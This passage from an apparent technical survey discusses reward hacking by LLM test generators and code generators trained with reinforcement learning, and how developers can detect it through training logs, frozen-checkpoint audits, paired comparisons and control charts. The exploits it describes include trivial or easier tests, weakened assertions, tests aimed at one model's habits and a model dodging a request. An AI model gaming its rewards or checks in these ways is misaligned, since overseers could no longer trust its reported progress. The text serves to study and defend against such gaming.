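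| Rewarded measure | How the score can rise without better tests | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion accuracy | easier inputs, or repeats of one safe test | accuracy on shared inputs, number of distinct tests |
| Share of valid tests in a suite | a suite with a single trivial test | number of tests per suite |
| Wrong programs rejected, invalid tests included | wrong expected outputs | share of correct programs rejected |
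| Wrong programs rejected by valid tests | many careless attempts, of which a few are valid | share of valid tests |
| Failures of the current code generator | tests aimed at that model's habits | wrong programs from other models |
| Mutation score | inputs suited to the mutation operators | real wrong programs |
| Agreement with generated programs | the most common misreading of the task | reference solutions |
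| Estimated μ | no rise needed, since harmless wrong tests cost nothing | results under the all-or-nothing rule |

The Code-A1 paper gives an example of tests aimed at one program. The task is the triplet problem from earlier, in which a program must list all distinct triplets that add up to a target. One program from the code generator sometimes lists the same triplet twice. Before training, the test generator wrote eight fairly varied tests, including an empty list and a list with no solution, and the faulty program passed them all. After training, all eight tests contained repeated values, and four of them were a negative number followed by copies of a number half its size, such as −4 2 2 2 2.

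The new tests expose the fault, so they are better against this program. But they no longer include the empty list or a list with no solution. The target is also 0 in all sixteen tests, old and new, so a program that ignores the target and looks for triplets that add up to 0 would pass them all. The code generator's program didn't make that mistake, so the test generator could earn no reward by checking for it.

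A reward based on mutation scores can encourage the wrong tests. With the three mutants of the frequency task, the weak test would earn a higher reward than the sharp one. Li and colleagues worried about a similar problem with faulty programs. It is easy to ask a model to write a bug that escapes a given test, but a test generator trained on such bugs might learn to detect artificial flaws instead of realistic ones, so they sampled ordinary attempts at the task and kept the ones that were wrong in a useful way.

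Repairing tests can go wrong for the same reason. Liang and colleagues describe a study in which models filled in missing assertions and repaired them, and repeated repair tended to favour assertions that were easier to pass. If a repair counts as successful when the test passes on the current program, weakening the assertion is often the simplest repair.

### Why the rewarded measure stops being independent evidence

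These exploits are instances of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Among tests that a model wrote before training, accuracy may correlate with general quality. Training then reinforces any change that raises accuracy, including changes unrelated to quality, such as using easier inputs.

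Suppose half of all training runs improve the tests and the other half only find an exploit. The rewarded measure rises in both cases, so a rise leaves the probability of real improvement at 50%. Now suppose a measure outside the reward rises in 80% of the runs with real improvement and 20% of the others. If this measure rises, the probability of real improvement goes up to 80%. The outside measure can therefore be more informative than the reward, even if it is cruder.

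A measure can lose some of its independence when it is used to choose a checkpoint, even if it isn't the reward. Lee and colleagues decided how long to train UTRL by computing its reward on 1,000 validation tasks. This is reasonable, but the chosen checkpoint's score will tend to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the best score will average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value.

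The classic experiments on this problem are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, usually after learning from human preferences. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the "true" score rose at first and then fell. When they chose the best of many sampled answers, the true score followed roughly

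R = d(a − bd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the original model's usual output, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. R reaches its peak at d = a/(2b), and optimising beyond that point makes the answers worse. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more labels, held up better.

Generated tests are also an imperfect measure of whether code is correct, so a code generator trained against them could in principle follow the same curve. Recent experiments mostly show the rising part. Wang and colleagues trained a 14B Qwen model using tests written by CURE's trained 4B model as the only reward. After 150 steps, the 14B model's improvements were comparable to those from reference tests, although only 72.2% of the 4B model's tests had been correct on CodeContests. UTRL trained its code generator for 370 steps on generated tests that a reference solution had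 checked. The generator reached 15.3% accuracy, compared with 15.9% when trained on reference tests. The gap was wider in the average share of reference tests passed, at 39.1% compared with 42.3%.

Code-A1 trained the 1.5B code generator on fixed sets of tests from different sources. Before training, the generator averaged 51.21 on three coding benchmarks.

| Source of the tests | Score after training |
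|---|---|
| Untrained test generator | 55.40 |
| Fine-tuned test generator | 56.22 |
| Code-A1's test generator | 56.75 |
| People | 56.23 |

Even the untrained model's tests produced more than four fifths of the improvement from human-written tests. Li and colleagues found larger differences between test sources. A 3B code generator trained on ATGen's tests clearly outperformed ones trained on tests from UTGen or an untrained Qwen model.

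So generated tests can be a useful reward, at least for a few hundred steps. These runs are too short to rule out a later decline, and most of the test generators stayed fixed while the code generator trained on their tests. The collapses described earlier occurred in models that kept producing their own labels, training on their majority answers to maths questions. In UTRL and Code-A1, exploits by the test generator appeared within about a hundred steps when a safeguard was missing.

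### When a reward can still serve as a monitor

Goodhart's law would not apply to a reward that measured exactly what people want from a test, because a higher reward would then mean better tests. A developer with accurate reference solutions and a wide range of wrong programs could reasonably argue that the reward is the best measure available, and that it would be a mistake to replace it with a cruder measure just because that measure is independent.

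UTRL provides some support for this argument, because the skills that raised its test generator's reward also helped with a different company's model. During training, the 4B generator earned reward only for rejecting programs from another copy of the same small model. Lee and colleagues then used its tests to choose among programs by GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points, compared with 7.5 points when the tests came from the same model fine-tuned on reference tests. With a 7B Qwen model as the test generator, UTRL's training gave a gain of 9.5 points and CURE's gave 7.3. The figures for untrained models in the same table seem to be copied from another experiment, so they can't serve as a baseline.

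The strength of the argument depends on the data behind the reward. The tasks must be new to the test generator, because a model can memorise the right outputs for tasks it has trained on. But new tasks aren't enough, because choosing easy inputs works just as well on them as on old ones. Accuracy can therefore rise on both without the tests getting any better at catching bugs.

The wrong programs have to be new too, and preferably come from several models. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the test generator has learned to catch one model's typical mistakes, as in the triplet example. The reference solutions have to be accurate and, if possible, different from the ones used in training. The measure also has to include correct programs that take different approaches, to catch tests that reject valid answers.

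Liang and colleagues recommend similar conditions for adversarial training: a frozen test generator, held-out tasks, independently collected errors and code generators from other model families. They also point out that rewarding one property, such as running without errors, doesn't show that another, such as correctness, has improved. A validity score isn't evidence that the tests are sharp, even with a perfect reference solution and a large pool of bugs.

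A developer can use the reward's formula to monitor the test generator by computing it on tasks, programs and reference solutions different from those used in training. The reward recorded during training can't serve this purpose, even if the formula is good, because it is computed on the training tasks and the code generator's latest programs.

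## What training logs show and hide

By the end of a training step, the system has run every program on every test. Recording average rewards, pass rates, the share of valid tests, response lengths and repeated inputs then takes almost no extra work, so developers watch these numbers during a run. Most of them depend on both the test generator and the code generator.

### What goes into a curve

A reward curve often averages several components. When Li and colleagues trained a code generator on tests from an untrained Qwen model, its average reward levelled off at about 0.7. Two of the three components rewarded formatting, and the third was the share of tests passed. The code generator soon scored 1.0 on both formatting components, so an average of 0.7 means that its programs passed only about 10% of the tests.

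Pass rates on tests from different generators aren't comparable either. Li and colleagues also show that a code generator passes ATGen's tests more often than UTGen's during training, and they take this as a sign that it learns more from ATGen's tests. But in the evaluation described earlier, 74% of ATGen's tests had the right output, compared with 32% of UTGen's. At those rates, even a perfect program would fail far more of UTGen's tests, so pass rates would differ even for equally good programs.

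An average pass rate also leaves out which programs pass which tests. Suppose sixteen programs pass half of sixteen tests on average. The tests can't rank the programs if every program passes the same eight and fails the other eight, but they might rank them well if each test splits the programs differently. A log can record how many programs pass each test. *CoSPlay* uses this count to replace tests that every program passes and to treat tests that only a few programs pass as suspect, because those tests may share one program's wrong logic. On a hard task, though, those few programs may be the correct ones. A log should also record the share of programs that pass every test, since *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) finds that the share of tests a program passes is not a reliable guide to how close it is to being correct.

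A test can count as a repeat if it has the same input as another test, or if exactly the same programs pass both. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) describes CoVer, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. CoVer samples 32 tests per task and keeps 16, giving low priority to both kinds of repeat. This pruning raised average code accuracy on five benchmarks from 34.27% to 35.94%. Two full training runs of the same system differed by 0.61 points, so the gain is probably real.

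Both counts can mislead as measures of variety. If all sixteen programs for a task are correct, they all pass every correct test, so the results are the same however varied the inputs are. Comparing the inputs avoids this problem but misses near-duplicates, such as −4 2 2 2 2 and −6 3 3 3 3 3 in Code-A1's tests for the triplet task. Simple features of the inputs, such as their length, the number of empty lists or the number of different targets, would show the loss of variety.

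Another common curve is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which VALTEST uses to judge single tests. When entropy falls, the model's responses are becoming more alike. But entropy is measured over the whole response, so it can stay high when the model varies its reasoning and still produces the same test input each time.

### The published curves for CURE and Code-A1

The CURE paper plots test accuracy, code accuracy and "estimated reward" against training steps, and Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as stable and promising. Test accuracy is measured against trusted reference solutions, and code accuracy against trusted reference tests. The reward also uses reference tests to sort the programs into correct and wrong. These references make all three curves more informative than a pass rate on generated tests. But Wang and colleagues don't say which tasks the curves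 come from, so the gains could include some memorisation of training tasks.

An improving code generator can also pull the reward curve down, because CURE's formula counts the wrong programs that a good test rejects without dividing by how many there are. A test that rejects 70% of them gets a reward of 7 when there are ten wrong programs and 3.5 when there are five. This makes no difference within a task, where every test is run on the same programs. The effect should be small for CURE, because the 14B model's accuracy on CodeContests rose only from 25.6% to 32.1%, which reduces the average number of wrong programs from 11.9 to 10.9 out of sixteen.

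For the 4B model, the paper also plots response length. The curve falls, but this model's reward penalised length, so the fall doesn't show whether the inputs became easier. Length also depends on the task. Before training, the average response was 2,419 tokens on MBPP and 7,309 on CodeForces, so a batch of harder tasks would raise the curve without any change in the model.

Code-A1 corrects wrong assertions before the programs run, so a rising pass rate can't come from fewer wrong assertions. It could still come from better programs or easier inputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that generated tests train the code generator as well as human-written tests do, because its reward closely tracks that of a model trained on human-written tests. But the two rewards are pass rates on different tests, so their similarity is weak evidence. The final scores on independent benchmarks are much stronger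 evidence for this conclusion.

The paper also compares the test generator's reward under three values of α, the weight on validity, and reports that α = 0.5 gives the highest sustained reward. But changing α changes the reward formula, so the heights of the three curves don't show which model writes the best tests. A suite with a validity of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.4 earns 0.4 when α is 0, 0.6 when it is 0.5 and 0.8 when it is 1.

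### When better tests catch fewer programs

Suppose a test generator's valid tests catch 90% of programs with obvious bugs and 20% of programs with subtle ones. At first, 80% of the code generator's wrong programs have obvious bugs. Later, the code generator has learned to avoid most obvious bugs, and 80% of its wrong programs have subtle ones.

| | Obvious bugs caught | Subtle bugs caught | Share of wrong programs with subtle bugs | Overall detection rate |
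|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 20% | 20% | **76%** |
| Later, same test generator | 90% | 20% | 80% | **34%** |
| Later, better test generator | 95% | 40% | 80% | **51%** |

Suppose the generated tests catch 20% of subtle bugs and 90% of other bugs. If the share of subtle bugs rises from 20% to 80%, the detection rate falls from 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, even though the test generator hasn't changed. If the generator meanwhile doubles its success on subtle bugs, the rate still falls to 50%. To keep the rate at 76%, the tests would have to catch 72.5% of the subtle bugs.

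The percentages are invented, but with ATGen's measured rates of 51% on easy bugs and 21% on hard ones, the same shift in the mixture would lower its overall rate from 45% to 27%.

A log can correct for much of this by reporting the detection rate separately for each kind of bug. In the example, both rates rise, from 90% to 95% and from 20% to 40%. The system has to sort the bugs without using the generated tests. CURE, for instance, already runs each program on the reference tests, so it could treat a program that fails most of them as having an obvious bug. The subtle bugs can still become harder to detect over time, but the proportion of obvious to subtle bugs no longer affects the rates.

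### When worse tests let more programs pass

Reading a rising pass rate as progress is the opposite mistake. Suppose the generated suites always accept correct programs and initially accept a quarter of the wrong ones. If 40% of the programs are correct, the initial pass rate is 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 55%. Here are three ways it could rise to 76%.

| | Correct programs | Wrong programs accepted | Pass rate |
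|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Better programs, same tests | 68% | 25% | **76%** |
| Same programs, weaker tests | 40% | 60% | **76%** |
| Worse programs, much weaker tests | 20% | 70% | **76%** |

The pass rate rises by 21 points in every case, including the one where the share of correct programs halves. Running the programs on a few reference tests would distinguish the cases.

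Something like the weaker-tests case occurred in Code-A1 when α was 1 and trivial tests inflated the code generator's reward. Nunez and Najafirad call this failure "permissiveness collapse". When they replaced CoVer's reward with the simple one from the CURE comparison, which gives credit for any test that all the correct programs pass, average code accuracy fell from 35.94% to 33.91%. This drop is consistent with weaker tests, but they measured only the programs. Their published training curve also plots only code accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the tests collapsed.

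*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) also reports a pass rate that rose while models got worse at programming. The paper studies code models retrained repeatedly on their own output. One filter selected programs by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model. The filter's pass rate, averaged across models, rose from about 17% to 24%. The training didn't use generated tests, so the result supports the general point about checks that a model applies to itself more than any claim about test generators.

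### Code-A1's Mistake Book

When a program fails a new test, Code-A1 adds the test to that task's list in the Mistake Book with a count of one. Each later failure raises the count and each pass lowers it, and the test leaves the list when its count reaches zero. The next time the task comes up, the system runs the new programs on both the listed tests and newly generated ones. Half of a program's reward then depends on the listed tests.

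Running the same programs on both the old and new tests helps distinguish better programs from easier tests. If the programs improve, they should pass more tests in both sets. If the pass rate rises only on the new tests, those tests have probably become easier.

But the old tests are a biased sample. Suppose an unchanging test generator writes equal numbers of easy tests, which every program passes, and hard tests, which 40% of programs pass. The pass rate on new tests is 70%. Only hard tests can enter the Mistake Book, so the pass rate on old tests is 40%. New tests look 30 percentage points easier than old ones, although the generator has not changed. A developer can therefore learn more from a change in the gap than from its size.

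The anchor also changes, because tests leave the list once programs can pass them. Suppose a program passes six of a task's ten recorded tests (60%), and those six leave the list. A later program passes two of the remaining four, so the recorded rate falls to 50%. If it also still passes the six that left, it passes 80% of the original ten. The counts slow this change but don't stop it. A separate list that never drops a test would stay fixed, but it would need more test runs.

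Faulty tests can accumulate for the same reason. The triplet tests that require sorted order would stay on the list as long as correct programs kept returning another order. The paper's excerpt from the Mistake Book includes two tests, with counts of 10 and 12, that expect `False` when `can_rearrange_to_palindrome` receives either "aaa" or "aa" along with the number 1. Both strings are already palindromes. The tests may still be right if the number changes what the function should check, but someone should look at any test that programs keep failing.

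Code-A1 trained for 111 steps with 256 tasks per step, or three passes through 9,688 tasks. Each task came up at most three times, so the system could rerun a task's old tests at most twice. The curve for old tests begins at step 38, when the second pass starts. The paper reports a surge in tests leaving the Mistake Book after that step and attributes it to bug fixes. Some of the surge must come from the schedule, since no test could leave until the system reran it.

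Removing the Mistake Book lowered the 1.5B code generator's score on HumanEval+ from 72.69% to 69.66%, a difference of about five problems out of 164. Its score fell from 34.82% to 33.73% on BigCodeBench but rose from 63.33% to 63.94% on MBPP+. Wang and colleagues attribute the overall benefit of the Mistake Book to less forgetting, because programs that bring back an old bug lose reward. This is plausible, but they don't mention repeated training runs. The result also concerns the Mistake Book as a training aid, so it doesn't show that comparing old and new tests detects drift.

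The ablation also shows that pass rates can be misleading. Early in training, the run with the Mistake Book had a lower overall pass rate than the run without it, because its programs also had to pass old, difficult tests. But the run with the Mistake Book produced the better code generator on average.

### Patterns that should prompt a check

A rising pass rate with less varied inputs is a reason to inspect the tests, because tests that cover fewer cases can miss more bugs. No published curve for CURE, Code-A1 or CoVer shows both. The best evidence that generated inputs become less varied comes from a related kind of training. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) trained a model to predict the output of small programs it had written. In one run, the number of tasks that exposed a mistaken belief about rounding fell from 60 to 20 within two rounds,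 and the number for a mistaken belief about integer division fell from 128 to 24. The model still unlearned most of both beliefs, so less varied inputs don't prove that the tests have become worse.

| Pattern in the log | Possible problem | Harmless explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on generated tests rises, scores on reference tests don't | easier tests | fewer wrong assertions | seen in Code-A1 with α at 1 |
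| Reward stays high while suites shrink | one trivial test per suite | the model drops redundant tests | seen in UTRL without its minimum |
| Entropy rises sharply | guessing | the model tries new kinds of tests | seen in Code-A1 with α at 0 |
| Programs and tests agree more often | a shared misreading | both are improving | seen with majority votes on maths answers; reasoning for tests |
| Pass rate rises while inputs become less varied | whole kinds of bugs go untested | the tests focus on the bugs that remain | reasoning, with indirect evidence of narrowing |
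| Validity rises while inputs get shorter | easier inputs | short inputs are enough for these tasks | reasoning |
| Every program passes a growing share of tests | trivial tests | the code generator solves more tasks | reasoning |

Some errors leave no pattern in such logs. Chauhan and colleagues also trained a model to misread "at most n" as "less than n", then let it write task descriptions and programs that implement them. In the first round of one run, all 431 of these programs that they could check gave the answer that fits the misreading. If they had compared the model's answers with the output of its own programs, the two would have agreed on the wrong answer.

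They later asked the model for tasks whose list does not contain the limit n, so that both readings give the same count. To find these tasks automatically, they selected those where the model's program and one written by the original model gave the same answer. In one run, this check picked out between 57 and 93 tasks per round, which would have looked like success in a log. But when they inspected the inputs, the limit was in the list in all 2,061 tasks they could check across their runs. The model had put the request into the task description instead, for example by adding that the limit itself doesn't count. Directly counting the lists without the limit would have shown the problem in the first round.

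## Audits with frozen checkpoints and independent models

A developer can read the training log carefully and still miss a decline in correctness. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small neural network learned to give answers that a faulty checker accepts. Its acceptance rate kept rising, but its share of correct answers eventually fell. The paper also shows that one training record can fit several histories of correctness, because the record doesn't distinguish correct answers from accepted errors. A developer has to get that information from an audit, a separate measurement on tasks and programs whose correctness people have already established.

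The audit of a test generator uses *frozen checkpoints*, saved copies of the model that no longer change. It should include held-out tasks, independently collected errors and programs from other model families, as Liang and colleagues recommend. They also suggest new repositories and new styles of specification, since skill at testing contest problems may not carry over to ordinary software projects.

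### An audit step by step

1. Before training, choose the audit tasks and remove them, with any close variants, from the training data.
2. For each task, collect several correct programs that take different approaches and a varied pool of wrong programs.
3. Write down which measures the audit will report and how large a fall will count as a decline.
4. During training, save the test generator and the code generator at regular intervals, along with the prompts, sampling settings and parser.
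5. Have every saved test generator write the same number of tests for every audit task. Keep the tests as written, before any step that corrects or discards the wrong ones.
6. Run all the tests on the same correct and wrong programs. Record the assertion accuracy, the share of correct programs that the tests reject and the detection rate.
7. Have every saved code generator write programs for the same tasks, sort the programs with the reference tests, and run every saved test generator's tests on them.
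8. Audit one checkpoint twice to see how much the scores vary by chance.

Liang and colleagues separate two sources of chance variation, random generation and unstable execution. UTRL allows a program ten seconds per test, so one that needs 9.9 seconds may pass on an idle server and fail on a busy one. Rerunning the saved tests shows how much of the variation comes from execution, and generating a new set shows the total.

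The first audit should take place before training, to give later ones a baseline. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) runs such an audit on checkers that score written explanations, using texts whose true reward is known by construction. Its *selection error* is the probability that a checker scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counting as half. Its *signed gap* is the average of the checker's score minus the true reward, and the paper calls a checker optimistic if this gap is positive. One checker that looked only at the final decision had a selection error of 0.504, about chance, because good and bad explanations contained the same decision word.

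Both measures also apply to generated tests. If a correct program passes 14 of 16 tests and a wrong one passes 8, the true rewards are 1 and 0, so the gaps are −0.125 and +0.5. The average gap is about +0.19, so the tests overestimate the reward on average, but they rank the two programs correctly. The correct ranking is enough for choosing a program, but a system that rewards the share of tests passed would give the wrong program half of the full reward.

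### Reading a grid of checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves the test generator and the code generator at the start, middle and end of training, then runs the tests from each saved test generator on the programs from each saved code generator. The numbers in this made-up grid are detection rates.

| Test generator | Programs from the start | Programs from the middle | Programs from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
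| Start | **70%** | 50% | 35% |
| Middle | 80% | **62%** | 46% |
| End | 76% | 57% | **41%** |

The training log contains only the bold diagonal, because training paired each test generator only with the code generator from the same point in the run. In the log, the tests seem to get worse throughout training.

The programs are the same throughout each column, so differences down a column show drift in the test generator rather than changes in the code generator. In every column, the tests improve by 10 to 12 points in the first half of training and lose 4 or 5 points in the second. Along each row, where the tests stay the same, they catch fewer of the later programs, so the code generator's remaining mistakes have become harder to catch.

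The grid also explains the log's final drop of 21 points. Running the middle test generator's tests on the final programs lowers the rate from 62% to 46%, and switching to the final test generator lowers it to 41%. The code generator therefore accounts for 16 points of the drop, and drift in the test generator accounts for 5. Making the two changes in the opposite order gives the same split here, but it won't always.

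If the last row were 62%, 58% and 52% instead, the ranking of the test generators would depend on the column. The final test generator would score higher than the middle one on the final programs (52% against 46%) but lower on the initial ones (62% against 80%). Training that aims tests at one program's weaknesses, as in Code-A1's triplet example, could produce this pattern. The developer would then need wrong programs from outside the training run to judge whether the test generator had improved in general.

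*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) warns against auditing only on a model's latest output. As the model masters one part of its task, its new output tests the checker less on that part, so the checker's score can fall even though the checker is as good as before. People commonly respond by retraining the checker on new output, but the paper finds that this can remove a skill the checker still had. The grid's first column guards against this mistake because it contains errors the code generator has since stopped making.

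In a system like CURE, where one model writes both tests and programs, the developer can use one checkpoint for the tests and another for the programs. Tests and programs are most likely to share misreadings of the problem when the same checkpoint writes both.

A three-by-three grid with 375 tasks, and sixteen tests and sixteen programs per task, takes 864,000 short program runs but only 36,000 model responses. Test generators that read the program first, as in ATGen and Code-A1, need nine sets of tests instead of three.

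### UTRL's partial grid

Lee and colleagues published UTRL measurements for four of the six possible pairings of three test generators with two code generators. The scores use UTRL's discrimination measure, and the first score comes from their report that the initial round of training added about 0.02.

| Test generator | Programs from the initial code generator | Programs from the trained code generator |
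|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 0.61 | not reported |
| After round one | 0.626 | 0.375 |
| After round two | not reported | 0.447 |

Only one model changes between each measured combination and the next. Training the code generator lowered the score by 0.25. The first round of training for the test generator raised it by about 0.02, and the second by about 0.07. The second round therefore improved the tests against the newer programs.

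Round two produced a larger gain, but it also lasted 100 steps instead of 50 and used a learning rate five times as high, so the gain doesn't prove that harder programs teach a test generator more. A fairer comparison would give a copy of the round-one test generator the same extra training against the initial code generator. Liang and colleagues recommend this kind of control, with equal budgets for fixed and refreshed programs.

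Running the round-two tests on the initial programs would show whether the test generator can still catch older mistakes. The larger selection gains described earlier are some evidence that it can.

Code-A1 compares old and new models in a complete two-by-two grid, but only at the beginning and end of training. In the made-up grid above, comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a 6-point gain on the initial programs and miss the decline from 80% to 76%.

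### CURE's test generator with outside models

Wang and colleagues, who built CURE, also used their trained 4B model to test programs from two OpenAI models. The table shows each OpenAI model's average accuracy over five benchmarks, and the last two columns use sixteen programs per task.

| Programs from | One program | Chosen by the OpenAI model's own tests | Chosen by CURE's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
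| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 48.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.2% | 64.4% | 66.2% |

CURE's tests gained 5.5 points over GPT-4o-mini's own tests and 1.8 points over GPT-4.1-mini's. Each comparison used the same code generator for both sets of tests, and CURE had not trained that generator, so the tests must be useful beyond CURE's own programs.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the rival tests come from a different model. Wang and colleagues report that the trained model was also a better tester than the untrained Qwen3-4B, which is the relevant baseline. They used only the final checkpoint, so the results can't show whether test quality peaked earlier in training.

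The gain for GPT-4.1-mini is also uneven, at 4.7 points on LiveBench and between 0.7 and 1.4 on the other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, 0.7 points is about four problems out of 511, measured in a single run.

### Training a fresh code generator

Another design is to train a new code generator on a fixed set of tests from the finished test generator. Wang and colleagues did this in the Code-A1 experiment described earlier. Training with the generated tests led to a score of 56.75, compared with 56.23 for human-written tests. Because the new code generator could not influence the tests, the result measures their usefulness as a reward without any adaptation between the two models.

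The lead of 0.52 points is too small to show that the generated tests are better, since CoVer's two runs of the same system differed by more. On BigCodeBench, the human-written tests were slightly ahead, at 34.23 to 34.17. The paper also doesn't say whether a reference solution corrected the generated tests first, as happens in Code-A1's training. If one did, wrong assertions couldn't have affected the result.

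In CURE's version of this experiment, the 14B code generator came from an earlier Qwen series than the 4B test generator. This is a better check of whether the tests work for more than one model, though both base models come from the same developer.

Neither experiment measures drift, because each used only the final test generator. Measuring drift this way would require training a new code generator for each checkpoint of the test generator. At 150 steps each, as in the CURE experiment, five checkpoints would take 750 training steps, more than twice the 350 that produced CURE's 14B model.

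### How many tests an audit needs

A developer might want to detect a fall in assertion accuracy from 80% to 75%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (the power). The formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

independent tests per checkpoint. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. A ten-point fall from 80% takes only 290 tests to detect, while a two-point fall takes about 6,500.

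Tests for the same task aren't independent, because a model that misreads the task tends to get many of them wrong. If the correlation within a task is 0.3 and each task has sixteen tests, the audit needs 1 + 15 × 0.3, or 5.5, times as many tests as it would if they were independent. That comes to about 6,000 tests, spread over 375 tasks.

| Tests per task | Tests needed per checkpoint | Tasks needed |
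|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 2,070 | 520 |
| 16 | 6,000 | 375 |
| 64 | 21,700 | 340 |

Beyond about sixteen tests per task, extra tests hardly help. Even with unlimited tests per task, an audit would still require about 327 tasks, so it is better to add tasks than tests.

These numbers assume that the two checkpoints are given different tasks. An audit gives both the same tasks, so the developer can calculate the change in accuracy on each task and average the changes. This *paired comparison* removes most of the variation between easy and hard tasks. If the two checkpoints' per-task accuracies have a correlation of 0.7, the audit needs about 113 tasks instead of 375. CURE's 200 evaluation tasks from CodeContests would be enough for a paired comparison but not an unpaired one.

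Pairing also works for best-of-N selection, where each task ends in success or failure. Only tasks where the old and new test generators have different outcomes affect the comparison. Suppose the new generator succeeds on 30 of 945 tasks where the old one failed, and fails on 18 where the old one succeeded. The net gain is 12 tasks, or 1.3 percentage points. If the two generators were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would still occur about 11% of the time, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

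A stable average can hide a decline on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Detecting a change within one quarter of the tasks takes roughly four times as many tasks overall as detecting a change of the same size in the average.

### Repeated checks and control charts

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one comparison. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. If the developer compares ten later checkpoints with the same initial measurement, the chance is about 29%, because an unusually high or low baseline affects all ten comparisons, so false alarms tend to occur together.

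The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of planned comparisons, which gives 0.5% each for ten comparisons. Keeping the power at 80% then takes about 70% more tasks, or roughly 190 instead of 113 in the paired example. The correction is smaller when fewer comparisons are planned.

A developer can monitor checkpoints with a *control chart*, a method factories use to monitor their processes. The basic chart raises an alarm when a score is more than three standard errors from its expected value. If the expected accuracy is 80% and the standard error is two points, the lower limit is 74%. The chart catches sudden drops, but it takes an average of about 44 checks to detect a lasting decline of one standard error.

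A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting declines. At each check, the developer subtracts the score from the target, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. Developers commonly set the allowance to half a standard error and the alarm to go off when the total exceeds five standard errors. In this example, the allowance is 1 point and the alarm threshold is 10 points.

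| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 78% | 77% | 78% | 76% | 77% | 78% | 76% |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | **13** |

No score falls below 74%, but the running total passes 10 at the eighth check. On average, this chart takes about ten checks to detect a lasting decline of one standard error.

Ten checks may still be too slow for a short run. UTRL trained its 4B test generator for 150 steps in total, so saving it every ten steps gives fifteen checkpoints. A few large paired comparisons would suit a run this short better. The target is also harder to set than in a factory, because training is supposed to raise accuracy. The developer may have to raise the target after a clear improvement, and any error in the new target will affect every later check.

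### Errors that independent models share

A frozen early checkpoint is useful for detecting change but poor at revealing mistakes that later checkpoints have kept. A kind of bug that no checkpoint's tests can catch lowers every row of the grid, so it never appears as a change. If the reference tests miss the bug too, the affected programs count as correct.

The remedy is to add programs from people and other model families. At the prices in the CURE paper, generating sixteen GPT-4o-mini programs for each of 375 tasks would cost about two dollars, and the developer can reuse the programs for every checkpoint. Checking which programs are correct takes more work, especially if the reference tests are weak.

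Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from some of the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% across 349 models in benchmark results from Hugging Face and 60% across 71 models in results from HELM, about double the baselines or higher. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so outside models may become less independent as they improve.

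Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers, but the comparison covered only 46 questions, and the evidence that the errors overlapped more than they would by chance was weak.

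These studies used multiple-choice questions, so models will inevitably agree on some wrong answers by chance. An expected output in a unit test can take many values, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. Agreement on a wrong output is therefore stronger evidence of a shared misreading, but the rates from multiple-choice questions don't show how common shared misreadings are in unit tests.

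Before choosing outside models, a developer can directly measure how much the models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks two models the same question several times and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. It then divides the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer.

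For example, two models might each make five predictions of the output for the frequency-task input 5 5 6 6 7. The right answer is 4. The first model answers 2 three times and 4 twice, while the second answers 2 twice, 3 once and 4 twice. Of the 25 pairs of answers, both models are right in four. In six of the remaining 21, both give the same wrong answer, 2, so the score is 6/21, or 29%. A low score over many tasks is a reason to include the outside model. The calculation requires tasks with trusted answers and repeated samples from every candidate, which adds to the work of setting up the audit.

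### Leaked and saturated audit sets

An audit set loses value if its tasks or answers reach the test generator. Liang and colleagues list training data, retrieval, existing tests and evaluation files among the possible routes. A developer can also leak information by reading the failed audit tests and changing the prompt or the training data to fix them.

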